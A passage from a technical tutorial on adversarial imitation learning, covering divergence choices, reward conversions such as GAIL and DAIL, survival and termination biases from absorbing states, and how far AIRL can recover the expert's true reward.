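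Suppose the agent has to choose between always going left and a mixed policy that goes left 30 percent of the time, right 30 percent, and straight into the obstacle 40 percent.

| Divergence | Always left | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| KL(agent‖expert) | 0.69 | infinite |
| KL(expert‖agent) | infinite | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.16 |

KL(agent‖expert) averages over what the agent does. It is infinite if the agent ever does something the expert never does, such as hitting the obstacle, but increases only a little if the agent leaves out one of the expert's options. Minimising it produces *mode-seeking* behaviour, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. KL(expert‖agent) averages over what the expert does, so it is infinite if the agent leaves out any of the expert's options, but increases only a little if the agent adds others. Minimising it produces *mode-covering* behaviour, and here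 it is lower for the mixed policy, which sometimes crashes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can favour either kind of behaviour. Here it is also lower for the mixed policy, but if that policy drove straight on 80 percent of the time, its divergence would be 0.42, higher than that of always going left.

Ke and colleagues tested this on a three-action problem like the one above and on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square. They computed the exact divergence of every available policy. The policy with the lowest KL(agent‖expert) followed one of the expert's routes, while those with the lowest KL(expert‖agent) and the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence interpolated between the routes. Policies trained by policy gradient showed the same pattern. Their method for KL(expert‖agent) used the plain ratio as the reward, and the policy learned from it, which is further evidence that the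 ratio carries a signal.

Ke and colleagues have weaker evidence from larger tasks. On MuJoCo tasks, both the mode-seeking method and GAIL kept getting stuck until the true reward was mixed in with a weight of 0.2. The mode-seeking method then did better than GAIL on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and about equally well on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. But the experts had only one way of running, so these tasks did not test the choice between routes. The agents also received the true reward, so they were not learning from imitation alone.

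When either route will do, mode-seeking is the safer failure. It is a drawback when variety matters, for example if the robot must be able to pass on the right when the left is blocked. An agent that always goes left also can't learn from its rewards that it underuses the right, because it receives rewards only for what it tries. Policies built on diffusion or flow matching can represent both routes, which makes the choice of divergence less important. *f-GAIL* (2020) avoids choosing in advance by learning the divergence along with the policy.

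### Searching for a better conversion

Every method so far estimates the ratio and then converts it into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that researchers have worked mostly on the estimate and neglected the conversion. They kept the discriminator's training fixed and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, search for a better conversion formula.

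The search started from four known rewards: the log-ratio, −log(1 − D), log D and FAIRL's. In each round, the language model received pairs of formulas as code, with their scores, and wrote new formulas combining their strengths. The researchers trained an agent with each new formula and measured the *Wasserstein distance* between its behaviour and the expert's, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move to match the other. The best formulas went on to the next round. The search tried 200 formulas in three hours, all on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders.

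The winner, which they call DAIL, is

r = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the log-ratio. It equals sigmoid(x) × sigmoid(2x), so it always lies between 0 and 1. For the three pairs it gives 0.72, 0.19 and 0.001. Compared with GAIL's rewards of 1.50, 0.61 and 0.10, it pays almost nothing for waiting. Chirra and colleagues think this is why it works. During training, most log-ratios lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching down to about −2, where the agent was acting almost at random. GAIL still pays for such behaviour, and DAIL hardly does.

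On the game used for the search, DAIL cut the Wasserstein distance by 20 percent and raised the score by 12.5 percent compared with GAIL, the best of the older rewards. The researchers then tested DAIL on two other simplified Atari games and five simulated control tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and 16 training runs per result. DAIL clearly did best on the games. On the control tasks it had the highest mean score, but a slightly lower median than the log-ratio reward. The log-ratio reward and log D did badly on the games. The researchers say this was probably because mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end a game early. FAIRL did badly on both sets of tasks.

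DAIL's advantage also depends on how the discriminator is trained. Chirra and colleagues compared it with GAIL under five ways of *regularising* the discriminator, meaning keeping it from fitting its data too closely. These are average scores over three games, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert:

| Regularisation | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
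| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The search selected DAIL on one of the three games, which gives DAIL an advantage. The estimate and the conversion evidently interact, so the best formula for one discriminator may not be the best for another.

Chirra and colleagues seem too pessimistic in saying that DAIL corresponds to no valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees. Its reward rises with the ratio everywhere, so it meets the condition above, with f′(w) = −1/((1 + w)(1 + w²)) for w = ρ_π/ρ_E. With an ideal discriminator, small steps on DAIL's reward therefore reduce a valid f-divergence, though not a standard one.

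### Inverse reinforcement learning in disguise

Adversarial imitation came out of Ho and Ermon's analysis of inverse reinforcement learning. They work with a cost c(s,a), which is a reward with its sign flipped. Their version of the inverse problem is to choose the cost that maximises

min_π [−H(π) + Σ ρ_π c] − Σ ρ_E c − ψ(c)

The *causal entropy* H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and ψ(c) is a penalty that rules out costs the designer considers implausible. Under the best cost, the expert does well and even the best alternative policy does badly. Reinforcement learning on that cost then finds the policy that minimises −H(π) + Σ ρ_π c.

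They proved that these two stages together produce the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

where ψ*(x) = max over c of [Σ c x − ψ(c)] is the *convex conjugate* of ψ. In words, ψ* is the largest cost difference between agent and expert that an adversary could find, after paying the penalty for the cost it picks. The learned cost has disappeared from the problem, and what remains is to bring two occupancy measures together.

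If ψ is constant, the adversary pays nothing extra for larger costs, so it could make any mismatch infinitely expensive. The only solution is ρ_π = ρ_E. Ho and Ermon's proof starts from a constrained problem: find the most random policy that satisfies ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, called a *dual variable* or Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint:

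−H(π) + Σ c(s,a) × (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a))

If the agent waits with its gripper open more often than the expert does, the learned cost c(s,a) of waiting goes up, and if it lifts less often than the expert, the cost of lifting goes down. GAIL alternates small updates to this cost and to the policy. It uses a cost regulariser ψ chosen so that its convex conjugate ψ* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to constants.

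The formulation is still in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), for example, uses it to study imitation among several agents. Under this formulation, the learned cost is whatever set of costs makes the agent's behaviour match the expert's. Several sets may do so, so we should be careful about reading the learned cost as the expert's motive.

### What a match guarantees

An agent with the expert's occupancy measure earns the same return as the expert, and no more, under any reward that depends only on the current state and action. This isn't guaranteed for rewards that also depend on earlier actions. For example, a reward for alternating between passing on the left and passing on the right is covered only if the state includes the previous choice.

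For an imperfect match, the loss depends on the *total variation distance*,

TV = ½ Σ |ρ_E − ρ_π|

which is the share of its time that the agent would have to reassign to match the expert. In the three-pair example, the agent does too little of A by 0.50 and too much of B and C by 0.05 and 0.45, so TV = 0.50. Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and R_max. In the worst case, the expert earns R_max on all the time that the agent has misplaced, and the agent earns nothing on it. Therefore

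|expert's return − agent's return| ≤ TV × R_max / (1 − γ)

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves this bound. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the gap in return in the example is at most 0.50/0.1 = 5. If the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for everything else, the expert's return is 7 and the agent's is 2. The gap is then exactly 5, so the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the reward.

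Training doesn't measure TV directly, but Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2) for either direction of KL, and a similar argument gives TV ≤ √(2 JS). The starting divergence of 0.955 guarantees only that the gap is below 6.9. If training brought it down to 0.02, TV would be at most 0.1 and the gap at most 1, when the highest possible return is 10. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) derives bounds of this kind for several f-divergences. Its constants are twice as large because it also allows negative rewards.

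These bounds grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a corresponding bound of ε × R_max/(1 − γ)² for a cloned policy whose action probabilities differ from the expert's by an average of ε in the states the expert visits. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000 instead of 100. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from compounding error. The comparison slightly favours adversarial imitation, though, because a small TV over whole occupancy measures is harder to achieve than a small ε.

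The size of the true reward matters as much as how closely the agent matches the expert. Suppose a collision has a reward of −1,000 and the agent spends a thousandth of its discounted time colliding, while the expert never does. With γ = 0.9, those collisions lower the agent's return by 0.001 × 1,000/0.1 = 10, which is as much as it would gain from a reward of 1 at every step. A discriminator would have trouble detecting such a rare difference, and the average log-ratio reward would barely change unless the discriminator was extremely confident.

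The bounds also refer to the expert's true occupancy measure, but the discriminator is trained on only a finite set of recordings. Suppose a driver passes on the left and right equally often, but all four demonstrations happen to show passes on the left. An agent that matches them perfectly has zero divergence from the recordings, but its total variation distance from the driver's true behaviour is at least 0.5.

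## Why does the sign of the reward change what the agent does?

The divergence results assume that every episode lasts equally long. In many tasks, however, the agent's actions determine when an episode ends. A simulated runner's episode stops when it falls over, and an arm's episode may stop when it has placed the block. In such tasks, whether the reward is mostly positive or negative can affect the agent's behaviour more than the demonstrations do.

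### What the agent earns after the last step

In reinforcement learning theory, the agent enters an *absorbing state* when an episode ends and never leaves it. The reward there is zero by convention. Designers who write a reward function by hand can choose the other rewards with that zero in mind, but nobody chooses a discriminator's rewards that way.

Suppose we add a constant c to the reward at every step. Over an episode of T steps, the return changes by

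c × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

If the episode length T is the same for every policy, adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If the agent can influence T, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones.

An untrained discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair isolates this effect. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.69 at every step, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99, an episode of 10 steps returns 6.6 and an episode of 100 steps returns 43.9. With log D as the reward, the returns are −6.6 and −43.9, so the short episode is better. The pull towards long episodes is called *survival bias*, and the pull towards short ones is called *termination bias*. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) traced both to the zero reward in the absorbing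 state.

### A loop that beats the expert's path

Their example has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. From the start, the agent can only move to the middle. From the middle, it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to the start. The expert goes straight to the goal in two moves. The agent goes back once before finishing, so it makes four moves. An ideal discriminator then gives these rewards:

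| Move | Expert's share | Agent's share | D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | near 0 | near 0 | very negative |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

With γ = 0.99 and the reward −log(1 − D), the two paths return

- direct: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78
- one loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

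The agent earns nothing for going back, but it can then collect the reward for the first move again. The direct path wins only if γ is below about 0.73. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The loop wins either way.)

Retraining the discriminator doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the agent now loops forever, only the expert moves to the goal, so D for that move rises towards 1 and its reward grows. But "start to middle" still makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so it still earns 0.69, and looping forever from the middle state is worth about 34.5. Finishing would be better only if D for the final move were within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, which no practical discriminator reaches.

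Under the log-ratio reward, the direct path has a return of 0.69. If D is 0.01 for going back, the reward for that move is −4.60 and the loop has a return of −3.88, so the agent gets a higher return by going straight to the goal.

### Why the log-ratio reward has a bias of its own

Negative rewards cause trouble when the agent can end the episode quickly in a way the expert doesn't. Suppose the reward is log D, each step of the task has D = 0.5 and so a reward of −0.69, and throwing the block off the table has D = 0.01, gives a reward of −4.61 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, throwing the block away at once gives the agent a higher return than doing any task that takes seven steps or more.

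The log-ratio reward can take either sign, but it can still have one of these problems early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell a clumsy agent from an expert. If D is about 0.1 on everything the agent does, the reward is about −2.2 per step. Staying upright for 100 steps then gives a discounted return of −139, while falling over after five gives −11. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents at this stage commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

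The bias outlasts early training, because with an ideal discriminator the average log-ratio reward stays below zero until the agent matches the expert. The bias shrinks as the agent improves, but an agent that has learned to fall over immediately may never reach the states where it could improve. Hand-written rewards can have the same problem. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) includes a survival term in its reward, partly to stop the robot from trying to end episodes early at the beginning of training.

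### Hopping without an expert

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the sign alone. They trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the reward −log(1 − D) and fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The agent used no demonstrations, but it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Hopper's own reward includes one point for every step the robot stays up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stayed upright without moving forward would get about the same score.

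This makes some of GAIL's early successes harder to interpret. Walker, Ant and Humanoid episodes also end when the robot falls, so part of GAIL's score on these tasks may come from the positive reward alone. The positive reward can't explain all of GAIL's success, since GAIL scored far above 1,000 on Hopper and matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

The same reward, −log(1 − D), failed when the task was to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka robot arm at a table with three blocks. One task was to reach a given block in as few steps as possible, and another was to push one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality by moving the gripper with a hand-held controller. With 600 demonstrations, the agent trained on this reward completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

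### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) drops the convention that the absorbing state is worth zero. It gives each state an extra input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and sets all other inputs to 0 in the absorbing state. At the end of every finished expert or agent episode, DAC adds a step from the absorbing state to itself. The discriminator scores this step like any other, so the agent receives a learned reward for finishing the episode.

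In the three-state example, the expert's episode now has three steps and the looping agent's has five. For the first move, D is 5/11 and −log(1 − D) is 0.61. For the final move and the absorbing state, D is 5/8 and the reward is 0.98. After finishing, the agent receives 0.98 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 98 at γ = 0.99. The return is 97.7 for the direct path, 96.4 for the path with one loop, and only 30.5 for endless looping. The agent no longer gains by staying alive, even though the reward is still always positive, because it also receives a positive reward after the end.

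On the Kuka tasks, DAC quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators. Kostrikov and colleagues also tested AIRL's discriminator with and without the learned absorbing reward. They concluded that AIRL needs this reward too, in its case to keep episodes from ending early.

DAC also needs only about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as GAIL, on average. It stores every transition the agent has made and trains both the discriminator and the policy on random samples from this store. It recomputes the reward for each sampled transition with the latest discriminator. Because the stored transitions come from all the agent's past policies, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of those policies, and its logit no longer estimates the log-ratio for the current one. Reweighting the samples would correct this in principle but could make training noisy, and DAC worked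 well without it.

Later work found the same bias in IQ-Learn, which has no discriminator. IQ-Learn learns the long-term value Q(s,a) directly and leaves the reward implicit, but it also sets the value of the absorbing state to zero. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) replaced the zero with r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving a reward r forever. With r = −2 for the agent's own endings and γ = 0.99, that is −200. With this correction, the agent learned the Humanoid task. Without it, the agent estimated the value of steps that ended the episode at only −2 to −6, and some training runs failed. In the failed runs, the agent estimated that continuing was about as bad as ending the episode, or worse.

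Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar formula in DAC and found it much less stable than learning the value step by step. It may work better in LS-IQ because its rewards have fixed targets, whereas in DAC the formula multiplies small changes in the discriminator's score for the absorbing state by 1/(1 − γ).

### When an episode can end in several ways

DAC uses one absorbing state for every kind of ending. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) objects that the agent may fail to distinguish success from failure as a result. Suppose the middle state of the example had a second exit, which the expert never uses. Taking it would earn almost nothing for that move, and then the same 98 that follows reaching the goal. The total would be 96.7, compared with 97.7 for doing the task properly, and noise in training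 could easily hide that difference.

They proposed keeping the usual zero at the end of an episode and using a *neutral* reward, one that can be positive or negative. They chose the log-ratio. To justify it, they imagined a perfect discriminator that gives R for every expert action. If other actions earn 0, an agent gains by looping forever just before the goal whenever γ is above 0.618. If other actions earn −R instead, each loop loses more reward than it gains, so looping doesn't benefit the agent for any γ. The agent also does worse by ending early through a wrong exit, since it gives up positive rewards and takes a penalty.

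This argument relies on expert actions keeping a positive reward. An ideal discriminator doesn't ensure that. In the three-state example, the expert's first move earns 0 because the agent makes it as often as the expert does. The argument therefore doesn't cover the phase in which nearly everything the agent does earns a negative reward.

Jena and colleagues tested the rewards on five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode in any case. In DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. These are the percentages of successful attempts:

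| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log-ratio | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The reward −log(1 − D) clearly failed, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. On Empty, a constant penalty was enough to solve the task without demonstrations. DAC's 26 percent on GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random, as the objection predicts. However, Jena and colleagues wrote their own on-policy version of DAC, which did not use the stored data. The log-ratio's advantage over log D is also less certain than it looks, because each figure comes from three training runs with 20 attempts each.

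The log-ratio did much worse on standard control tasks. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas, with no learned reward for the absorbing state. These are the scores for three of them with GAIL and five demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is about expert level:

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | BipedalWalker |
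|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| log-ratio | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The three rewards do about equally well on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. Only the positive reward works on the other four tasks, where a fall or a bad posture ends the episode. Survival bias was probably present in those four tasks and helped, because a good agent stays up for a long time in all of them. Wang and Li instead suggest that the bias may be less widespread than people think.

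In their other results, the log-ratio did very well on BipedalWalker with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, so early termination isn't inevitable. A positive sign also isn't sufficient for good performance. The reward e^D lies between 1 and 2.72, so even the least expert-like step earns more than a third of the maximum. This reward failed on Ant and scored only 0.56 on Hopper and 0.24 on Walker2d, while using D itself as the reward reached expert level on all three.

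Implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built two small tasks to test for these biases. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode. Each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 task, where longer episodes are better, but did worse than random in the −1 task, where shorter ones are better. A third implementation had the opposite bias.

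### Half a million trained agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues ran the largest study of these choices, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable settings, including the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the absorbing state, and trained over 500,000 agents with random combinations of them. Five of the ten tasks were simulated running tasks, and in the others a five-fingered robot hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations. For each value of a setting, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a user could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. Varying everything at once makes it less likely that one formula wins only because the other settings happen to suit it.

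In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to mean better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but only without the learned absorbing reward. Orsini and colleagues concluded that this advantage came largely from the reward's bias and much less from imitating the expert, which confirms the diagnosis in DAC on a much larger scale. With the absorbing reward, the log-ratio did best on every task with machine-generated demonstrations. log D was only slightly behind, and −log(1 − D) did worse on Humanoid and the pen task. FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others in a first round of experiments, probably because its exponential term can become very large.

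Some of the other settings mattered more than the reward formula. Rescaling the inputs to a common range could greatly improve or harm performance, depending on the task. Starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had suggested, helped very little, because the untrained discriminator's rewards soon spoiled the policy. On the four easiest running tasks, the discriminator needed no regularisation. On harder tasks, spectral normalisation was best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, came close. In the later game experiments by Chirra and colleagues, however, spectral normalisation more than halved GAIL's score.

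### Human demonstrators behave differently

Most imitation experiments use demonstrations from another trained policy because they are easy to produce in large numbers. Orsini and colleagues had both human and machine-generated demonstrations for the door and hammer tasks, and the best settings differed between the two. With human demonstrations, the reward −log(1 − D) did better than the log-ratio, and the discriminator needed more regularisation, a smaller network and a lower learning rate. The discriminator also did better without the expert's actions as input, whereas including them helped on most tasks with machine-generated demonstrations.

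Survival bias can't explain the change in the best reward, because the agent's episodes on these two tasks always lasted 200 steps. The human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps. People also pause to think, so in the same state they usually do nothing but occasionally make the decisive movement. Some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures. For these reasons, the agent may be unable to match the human data exactly, however long it trains.

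Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as −log(1 − D) does, works better here. That divergence is bounded, so a mismatch the agent can't remove has a limited effect, whereas the KL divergence behind the log-ratio reward can become infinite. The explanation is plausible but untested. The two tasks show that a reward formula chosen on machine-generated demonstrations may be wrong for human ones, but they are too few to support a general rule about human data.

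### Choosing the sign, or fixing the length

The problem also affects current robot policies. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes it for manipulation tasks that end on success. With positive rewards, the agent never completes the task, because continuing the episode lets it collect more reward. The paper derives its reward from a policy's action probabilities instead of a discriminator, and subtracts the reward's largest possible value so that no step earns a positive reward. This is sensible if success is the only way to end an episode, but if dropping the object also ends it, an always-negative reward brings back termination bias.

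Another solution is to give every episode the same length, for example by letting the simulation continue after a fall. Chirra and colleagues did this on their control tasks, using 1,000 steps per episode, and the log-ratio reward slightly outperformed GAIL's. It did poorly only on the games, where episodes could end early, as one would expect if the sign were responsible. They didn't fix the length of the games because that made the agents play much worse.

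Fixed episode lengths also make experiments easier to interpret. According to the documentation of imitation, a code library for these algorithms, a designer's rule for ending an episode contains information about the task. In CartPole, where the episode ends when the pole falls, an algorithm only has to learn that the reward is positive to do well. A learned absorbing reward removes the bias, but every algorithm can still exploit this information. By default, the library does not allow GAIL or AIRL to be trained on tasks whose episodes vary in length.

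## Can the expert's true reward be recovered?

An agent can imitate the expert without knowing the expert's reward, but it needs that reward if conditions change and it has to find new behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a similar example from economics, a tax on financial transactions. To predict the tax's effect, a government has to know what investors want, not just how they trade today.

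### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and so does adding a constant if every episode has the same length. A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*. It takes any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces the reward r with

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an endless episode, the added terms cancel in pairs:

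[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

For example, suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with a goal at the left end and a ditch at the right end. In the middle it can press "left" or "right", and from either end it can only return to the middle. The true reward is 1 for a step spent at the goal and −1 for a step spent in the ditch. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 at the goal, −1 in the ditch and 0 in the middle, shaping gives the right-hand column:

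| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, press "left" | 0 | 0.9 |
| Middle, press "right" | 0 | −0.9 |
| Goal, return | 1 | 0 |
| Ditch, return | −1 | 0 |

The shaped reward arrives one step earlier, when the robot presses the button. A robot that always presses "left" gets a return of 4.74 under either reward, so you can't tell from its behaviour which reward it is following.

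Now suppose someone swaps the controls, so that "left" leads to the ditch. A robot that retrains on the true reward learns to press "right" and again earns 4.74. A robot that retrains on the reward in the shaped column still gets 0.9 for pressing "left", so it drives into the ditch every time, for a true return of −4.74. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses a similar three-state example to explain why learned rewards often fail in new conditions.

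Shaping does harm here only because the table assigns the reward to a button. If we computed Φ(s′) from the state the robot actually reached, the shaping terms would still cancel after the swap. A reward network that takes only the state and action as input can't do this, so its rewards still reflect where each action led before the swap.

### One free number for every state

An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. Much of the theory therefore assumes an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, and so sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are. Let Q(s,a) be the return this expert can expect after taking action a in state s, with the entropy bonus included. The value of the state and the expert's policy are then

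V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The *advantage* of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), equals log π_E(a|s). In the corridor, this expert presses "left" 86 percent of the time and "right" 14 percent. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.8, which is the difference in Q between the two buttons. The frequency of the expert's mistakes therefore shows how strongly it prefers the goal to the ditch.

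Even with this extra information, the reward remains ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards that fit such a policy are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and v can be any function of the state. To see why, count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, however many demonstrations there are.

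The function v is the expert's value function. The policy shows how strongly the expert prefers each action overall, but not how much of that preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the states that follow. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward log π_E(a|s), which treats that whole preference as immediate reward.

### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

When GAIL's training ends, D is 0.5 everywhere, so the discriminator no longer contains any of these rewards. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proposed a discriminator that would still contain one.

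Their version classifies whole trajectories τ. As with single pairs, the ideal discriminator is p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), where p and q are the trajectory's probabilities under the expert and the agent. An image generator usually can't compute q for its own output, but a policy can compute the probability of each of its actions. Finn and colleagues therefore put the known q into the formula and left the network to estimate only p:

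D(τ) = (exp f(τ) / Z) / (exp f(τ) / Z + q(τ))

Here f(τ) is the learned reward summed along the trajectory, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Finn and colleagues use a cost, which is −f.) The discriminator is ideal when exp f(τ)/Z equals p(τ), whatever the agent does, so f has a fixed target, unlike GAIL's logit.

Training this discriminator is also provably equivalent to *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, an older method that searches for the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. That method assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

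Finn and colleagues did not test the idea. Fu and colleagues did, and it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks, because a discriminator trained on whole trajectories overfits easily. Their own method, AIRL, applies the formula to single state-action pairs:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The odds D/(1 − D) are exp f(s,a)/π(a|s), and therefore

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

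The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so an agent that maximises the log-ratio reward maximises f plus a bonus for varied actions. The expert is assumed to maximise the true reward plus the same bonus.

### Why an unrestricted f becomes the advantage

When the agent matches the expert, D is 0.5 for every pair. This requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), so f equals log π_E(a|s), the expert's advantage. In the corridor, f ends up at −0.15 for "left" and −1.95 for "right". The log-ratio reward is zero for both buttons, but f is still higher for "left", the button the expert prefers.

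Before the match, f also depends on the agent. The ideal odds are ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a), and each occupancy is the share of time spent in the state multiplied by the probability of the action. Therefore

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(expert's share of time in s / agent's share of time in s)

The second term disappears only when both visit every state equally often. Using single pairs instead of trajectories made training practical, but the target is no longer fixed, as it was in Finn and colleagues' version. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that f need not be the advantage for any reward during training.

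The advantage is also a poor reward to use in a different environment. It is what Cao and colleagues' formula gives when v = 0, so it rewards the robot for pressing the buttons the expert pressed, even if those buttons now have different effects. After the controls are swapped, "left" still has the higher f.

### Separating the goal from the shaping

AIRL's remedy is to build f from two functions of the state:

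f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, the expert's advantage has the same form:

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

So g can serve as the reward, while h serves as the value function and absorbs the shaping. After training, the user keeps g and discards h. In the corridor, V is 5.54 in the middle, 5.99 at the goal and 3.99 in the ditch. Pressing "left" then gives f = 0 + 0.9 × 5.99 − 5.54 = −0.15, as it should. Meanwhile, g is 1 at the goal, −1 in the ditch and 0 in the middle. When the robot is retrained on g after the swap, it presses "right".

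This works only if training has no other way of dividing f between g and h. Fu and colleagues gave a condition for this called *decomposability*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, A counts as linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

Their first theorem applies to any method that learns a reward. Suppose the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r′(s) both depend only on the state and lead to the same entropy-maximising policy in the training environment. If the dynamics are decomposable, then r′(s) = r(s) + constant, so the learned reward also gives the right behaviour under any other dynamics.

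Their second theorem concerns AIRL itself. It adds the assumptions that the dynamics are deterministic and that training has reached the ideal f. Then

g(s) = r(s) + constant, and h(s) = V(s) + constant

The proof of the first theorem starts from the fact that two rewards with the same policy have Q-functions that differ only by some function F(s). Substituting this into the equation that defines Q gives, for every next state s′ that the agent can reach from s,

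r′(s) − r(s) = γF(s′) − F(s)

The left-hand side does not depend on s′, so F has the same value at all the states reachable from s. The links extend this to every state in the environment, so F is a constant c, and r′(s) − r(s) = (γ − 1)c. For the second theorem, we set g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) equal to r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), move every term that depends on s to one side, and argue in the same way.

### When the conditions fail

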